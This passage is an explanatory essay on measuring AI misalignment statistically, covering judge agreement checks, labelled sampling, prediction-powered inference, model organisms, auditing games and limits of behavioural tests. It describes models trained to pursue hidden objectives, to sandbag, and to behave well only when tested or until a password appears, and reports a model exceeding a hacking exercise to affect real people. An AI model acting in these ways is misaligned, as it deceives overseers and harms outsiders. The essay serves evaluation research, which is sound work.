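Suppose we require each judge to be right on at least 70% of the pairs where A is really better, and likewise for B and for ties. The researchers chose A only four times, so they can meet the requirement only if A is really better in at most five pairs. GPT-4 chose B ten times, which allows at most 14 pairs where B is really better. The researchers called three ties, which allows at most four real ties. That makes at most 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one judge must fall short, though this check can't show which.

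Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm also goes off when the requirement is 50%, but it shouldn't. If A is better in six pairs, B is better in 14 and five are ties, both judges could have given the grades they did and still be right more than half the time in every category. GPT-4 could have judged 5 of 6, 10 of 14 and 5 of 5 correctly, and the researchers 4 of 6, 14 of 14 and 3 of 5.

Both judges failed the 50% requirement. Human experts' votes favored A in four pairs and B in 14, with seven ties. GPT-4 was right on only 25% of the pairs where A was better, and the researchers were right on only 14% of the ties. So if an alarm set at 50% had not gone off, that would have been no evidence that the judges were good enough.

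Comparing the judges' choices on each pair can reveal more than comparing their totals. Two judges might each choose A ten times and "tie" ten times but never agree on the same pair. At most one of them is right on each pair, so at least one judge is right no more than half the time. As Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, no version of the alarm can detect a mistake that all the judges share.

### Labelling a sample of the confident answers

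Finding shared mistakes requires labels, which are most useful for cases with high confidence scores because confident misalignment is hidden among them. Developers can draw a random sample of those cases and have people check each one.

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly sampled answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n answers without an error put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labeled answers with no errors. The limit is the same whether the sample comes from ten thousand answers or ten million.

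If they find 18 errors, the estimated rate is 6%. A common way to compute the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 300, the interval runs from 3.8% to 9.3%. A developer who can tolerate 10% errors may accept this result, but one who can tolerate 2% may not, however confident the model is.

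The calculation holds only if the sample is random and comes from the cases the model will face in use. It can fail unnoticed if reviewers skip the cases that are hardest to check. It also fails if developers choose a filter because it did well on the labels used in the calculation. Suppose they test ten filters, each with a true error rate of 1% and its own 300 labels. There is about a 40% chance that at least one filter will show no errors. They therefore need fresh labels for the filter they pick.

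An overall error rate can also hide a weak subject, as with the medical assistant that was right about anatomy and often wrong about drug interactions. If the 300 cases cover ten subjects equally, each subject has 30 cases, and 30 cases without an error only bound that subject's error rate at about 10%. The count also gives every error the same weight, so developers should sample high-stakes cases separately.

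### Combining a few labels with many scores

A cheap automatic score can make each label go further. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a form that we can write for error rates as

estimate = λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases) + average of (label − λ × prediction) on labelled cases.

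The label is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the prediction is a guess at the label. The second term measures the error in the predictions and corrects for it. As *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes, λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 uses the labels alone.

Suppose a second model flags 3% of 10,000 unlabelled answers as wrong. In a random sample of 300 other answers, people find 18 errors, or 6%. The second model flags 12 of those 18 and nothing else in the sample, or 4%. With λ = 1, the estimate is

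3% + (6% − 4%) = 5%.

The estimate is lower than 6% because the labelled sample contained more flagged answers than usual, and so probably more errors. The estimate's 95% interval is about 3.4% to 6.6%. Getting an interval that narrow from labels alone would take 700 to 800 labels.

Counting the second model's flags as labels would give 3%, with an interval of 2.7% to 3.3%. This far more precise estimate measures how often the model flags answers, not how often the answers are wrong. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) makes the same criticism of this shortcut and of an earlier correction for it, and finds that the intervals of Angelopoulos and colleagues cover the true value as often as they should.

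For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are biased. Bad predictions can only make it less precise, and a suitable λ prevents that. With many unlabelled cases and the best λ, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of labels by 25%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 64%.

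Developers can use this to measure how useful a confidence score is. Across all of a model's answers, self-consistency often correlates with correctness, which reduces the number of labels needed. But among answers with near-perfect agreement, the score barely varies, so it can hardly correlate with correctness. If it predicts a 1% error rate for all of them, the estimate in the example is 1% + (6% − 1%) = 6%, the same as the estimate from the labels alone. The method is still correct for these answers, but the confidence score doesn't improve the estimate.

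### Testing the measure on a model known to be bad

Labels show how often one model errs. To test whether a measure can detect misalignment at all, developers can run it on a model that someone has deliberately misaligned. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed for study.

One widely used kind of misaligned model is made by training on narrow bad examples, which leads the model to misbehave on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The first such models were trained on insecure computer code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead used examples such as bad medical advice. Up to 40% of their models' responses were misaligned and about 99% were coherent, compared with 6% and 67% for a similar model trained on insecure code. A response counted as coherent if it made sense,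 whether or not the model would repeat it. A score that rewarded coherence would have ranked the more misaligned models higher.

Researchers avoid this mistake by scoring the two properties separately. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a judge model rates each response once for alignment and once for coherence. A response counts as emergently misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count. The misalignment rate leaves out refusals, code and responses whose ratings the program could not read. If 12 of 100 responses are misaligned and 40 of the others are refusals, leaving out the refusals raises the rate from 12% to 20%.

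Training a known-bad model can take little data. Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can reinforce sycophancy, needed only about 20 examples to make a model sycophantic and about 1,000 to make one exploit flaws in scoring. They trained each of their smaller models five times with different random seeds. Repeating the training this way helps show whether a measure responds to the fault itself or to an accident of one training run.

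Even a perfect result on a few models proves little. If a measure detects five out of five independently made bad models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. Testing five models made with the same recipe is also less informative than testing five models with different faults.

An auditing game is a harder test, because the investigators don't know what the fault is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated raters used in training would score highly, even where those raters were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

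A later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had a less encouraging result. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose in certain situations, and another team could not reliably pick them out. Looking only at outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which caused false alarms.

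A planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one, or harder if someone hid it carefully. Missing a planted fault is therefore strong evidence against a measure, but finding one is weaker evidence for it.

### When the target is wrong or disputed

All these methods measure agreement with a target, so they inherit its mistakes. Suppose 18 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, but the labellers share the misconception behind half of them. They find nine errors and report a rate of 3%, with an interval of 1.6% to 5.6%, which excludes the true rate of 6%. Labelling more answers would only narrow the interval around 3%. A second labeller with the same training would probably miss the same errors. Observed outcomes or specialists from another field would be more likely to reveal them.

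Sometimes no label will satisfy everyone. Even the experts who compared chatbot responses for MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. If 60 of 100 people find a response acceptable and 40 don't, any single label will match the judgment of at most 60 of them. Developers can record the split or decide whose standard applies, but collecting more labels or using better statistics won't settle the disagreement.

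*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, shows how a benchmark can avoid some of these cases. Its main experiments test whether four language models can reproduce people's judgements of which responses are aligned. They use only the 3,356 responses that people had marked as clearly aligned or misaligned. The paper analyses responses marked "partially aligned" or "not applicable" separately. High agreement on the clear responses would be weak evidence of agreement on the borderline ones, where people are probably most likely to differ. The four models also come from the same families as the models that wrote the responses, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

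### Models that behave differently when tested

Even a correct target applies only to behaviour that testers observe, so a system like Young's gardener Beta, which behaves well only during visits, would pass.

A recent incident shows how hard this possibility is to rule out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with an interval of 11% to 35% for runs of this exercise).

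XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the test. Either would lower the rate of bad actions, so counting bad actions can't show which explanation is right. Testers would have to vary the signs that the models are being tested, as Young suggests.

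### Whether finite tests can identify a goal

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this concern into a theorem. It assumes that testers observe a finite set of interactions, that models can act on cues correlated with being tested, and that two models with different goals behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can tell the two models apart.

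The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two models behave identically in every tested interaction, the tests can't distinguish them, even if neither model can recognise a test. The theorem does not show whether training is likely to produce such a pair. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and does not conclude that testing is useless.

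Suppose that before any tests, we think a model is aligned with probability 80%, openly misaligned with probability 12%, and misaligned only outside tests with probability 8%. If it passes thorough tests, we can rule out open misalignment, and the probability that it is aligned rises to 80/88, or 91%. Further tests of the same kind leave it at 91%, because the model would pass in both remaining cases, so raising it further takes a different kind of evidence.

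Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the test layouts but are present only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
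| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The result came from 100,000 runs per agent in each setting, and more runs of the same test would not have helped. But the second agent must have failed about 97% of the time without the guardrails, so a single test without them would very probably have exposed it. The example is therefore also a good reason to vary the tests.

In another demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when the prompt contained a fixed sentence about evaluation, and a "comply" label when it contained one about deployment. The model did this every time on new questions. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model whose behaviour in tests doesn't reveal its behaviour elsewhere, but not that such a model would arise by accident.

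The behaviour also failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the two sentences. Out of 2,880 attempts, the model gave the intended label in 15.9% and no valid label in two-thirds. In the 1,440 attempts with reworded deployment sentences, it gave the "comply" label only once. Santos-Grueiro sees this as further evidence that tests reveal little about a model. But a tester who tried a few rewordings would have seen at once that something was wrong, which again suggests that varied tests are worth running, although a model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to catch.

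The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, assuming the two settings are equally common. The probability of any action can then differ between the settings by at most

√(2I).

If I is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the model can always recognise a test, I is ln 2 and the formula gives 118 percentage points, which is no limit. Developers can therefore limit how far any model can hide its behaviour, whatever its goal, by making tests harder to distinguish from real use.

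But the limit applies to average behaviour, so it gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose a password appears in one real conversation in 1,000 and never in a test. A model could behave perfectly until it saw the password and then do something catastrophic. The password adds only about 0.0003 nats of information, which keeps the limit below 3 percentage points, but one catastrophic action in 1,000 conversations is far too many.

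Santos-Grueiro argues that ruling out such models requires evidence from inside them, but notes that nobody has yet established which internal features correspond to robust alignment. The first auditing game gives some support to the argument for internal evidence, since the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's weights or training data.

### Would the methods detect a higher risk?

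When an assessment finds no misalignment, its value depends on how likely it was to detect misalignment if there was any. Suppose the prior probability that a model is seriously misaligned is 10%, and the assessment never raises a false alarm.

| Chance of detecting misalignment | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Using known-bad models is the most direct way to estimate the first column. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a related argument. It concludes that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the company's models, based partly on experience with training processes designed to cause misalignment. It also draws on an assessment of the models themselves, and lists as a limitation that they may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

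Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

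METR (2026) had also raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. If today's models are safe mostly because they can't do much harm, a more capable model needs its own evidence of safety, even if it gets the same clean result.

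Training can also make an assessment less sensitive over time. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. A benchmark that detected a planted fault last year may miss it in a model whose training rewarded good scores on similar questions. Developers would have to plant the fault again in the new model to find out.

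Outside evaluators need enough access to plant a fault in a model and see whether the assessment finds it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not run this test. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, although it redacted nothing.
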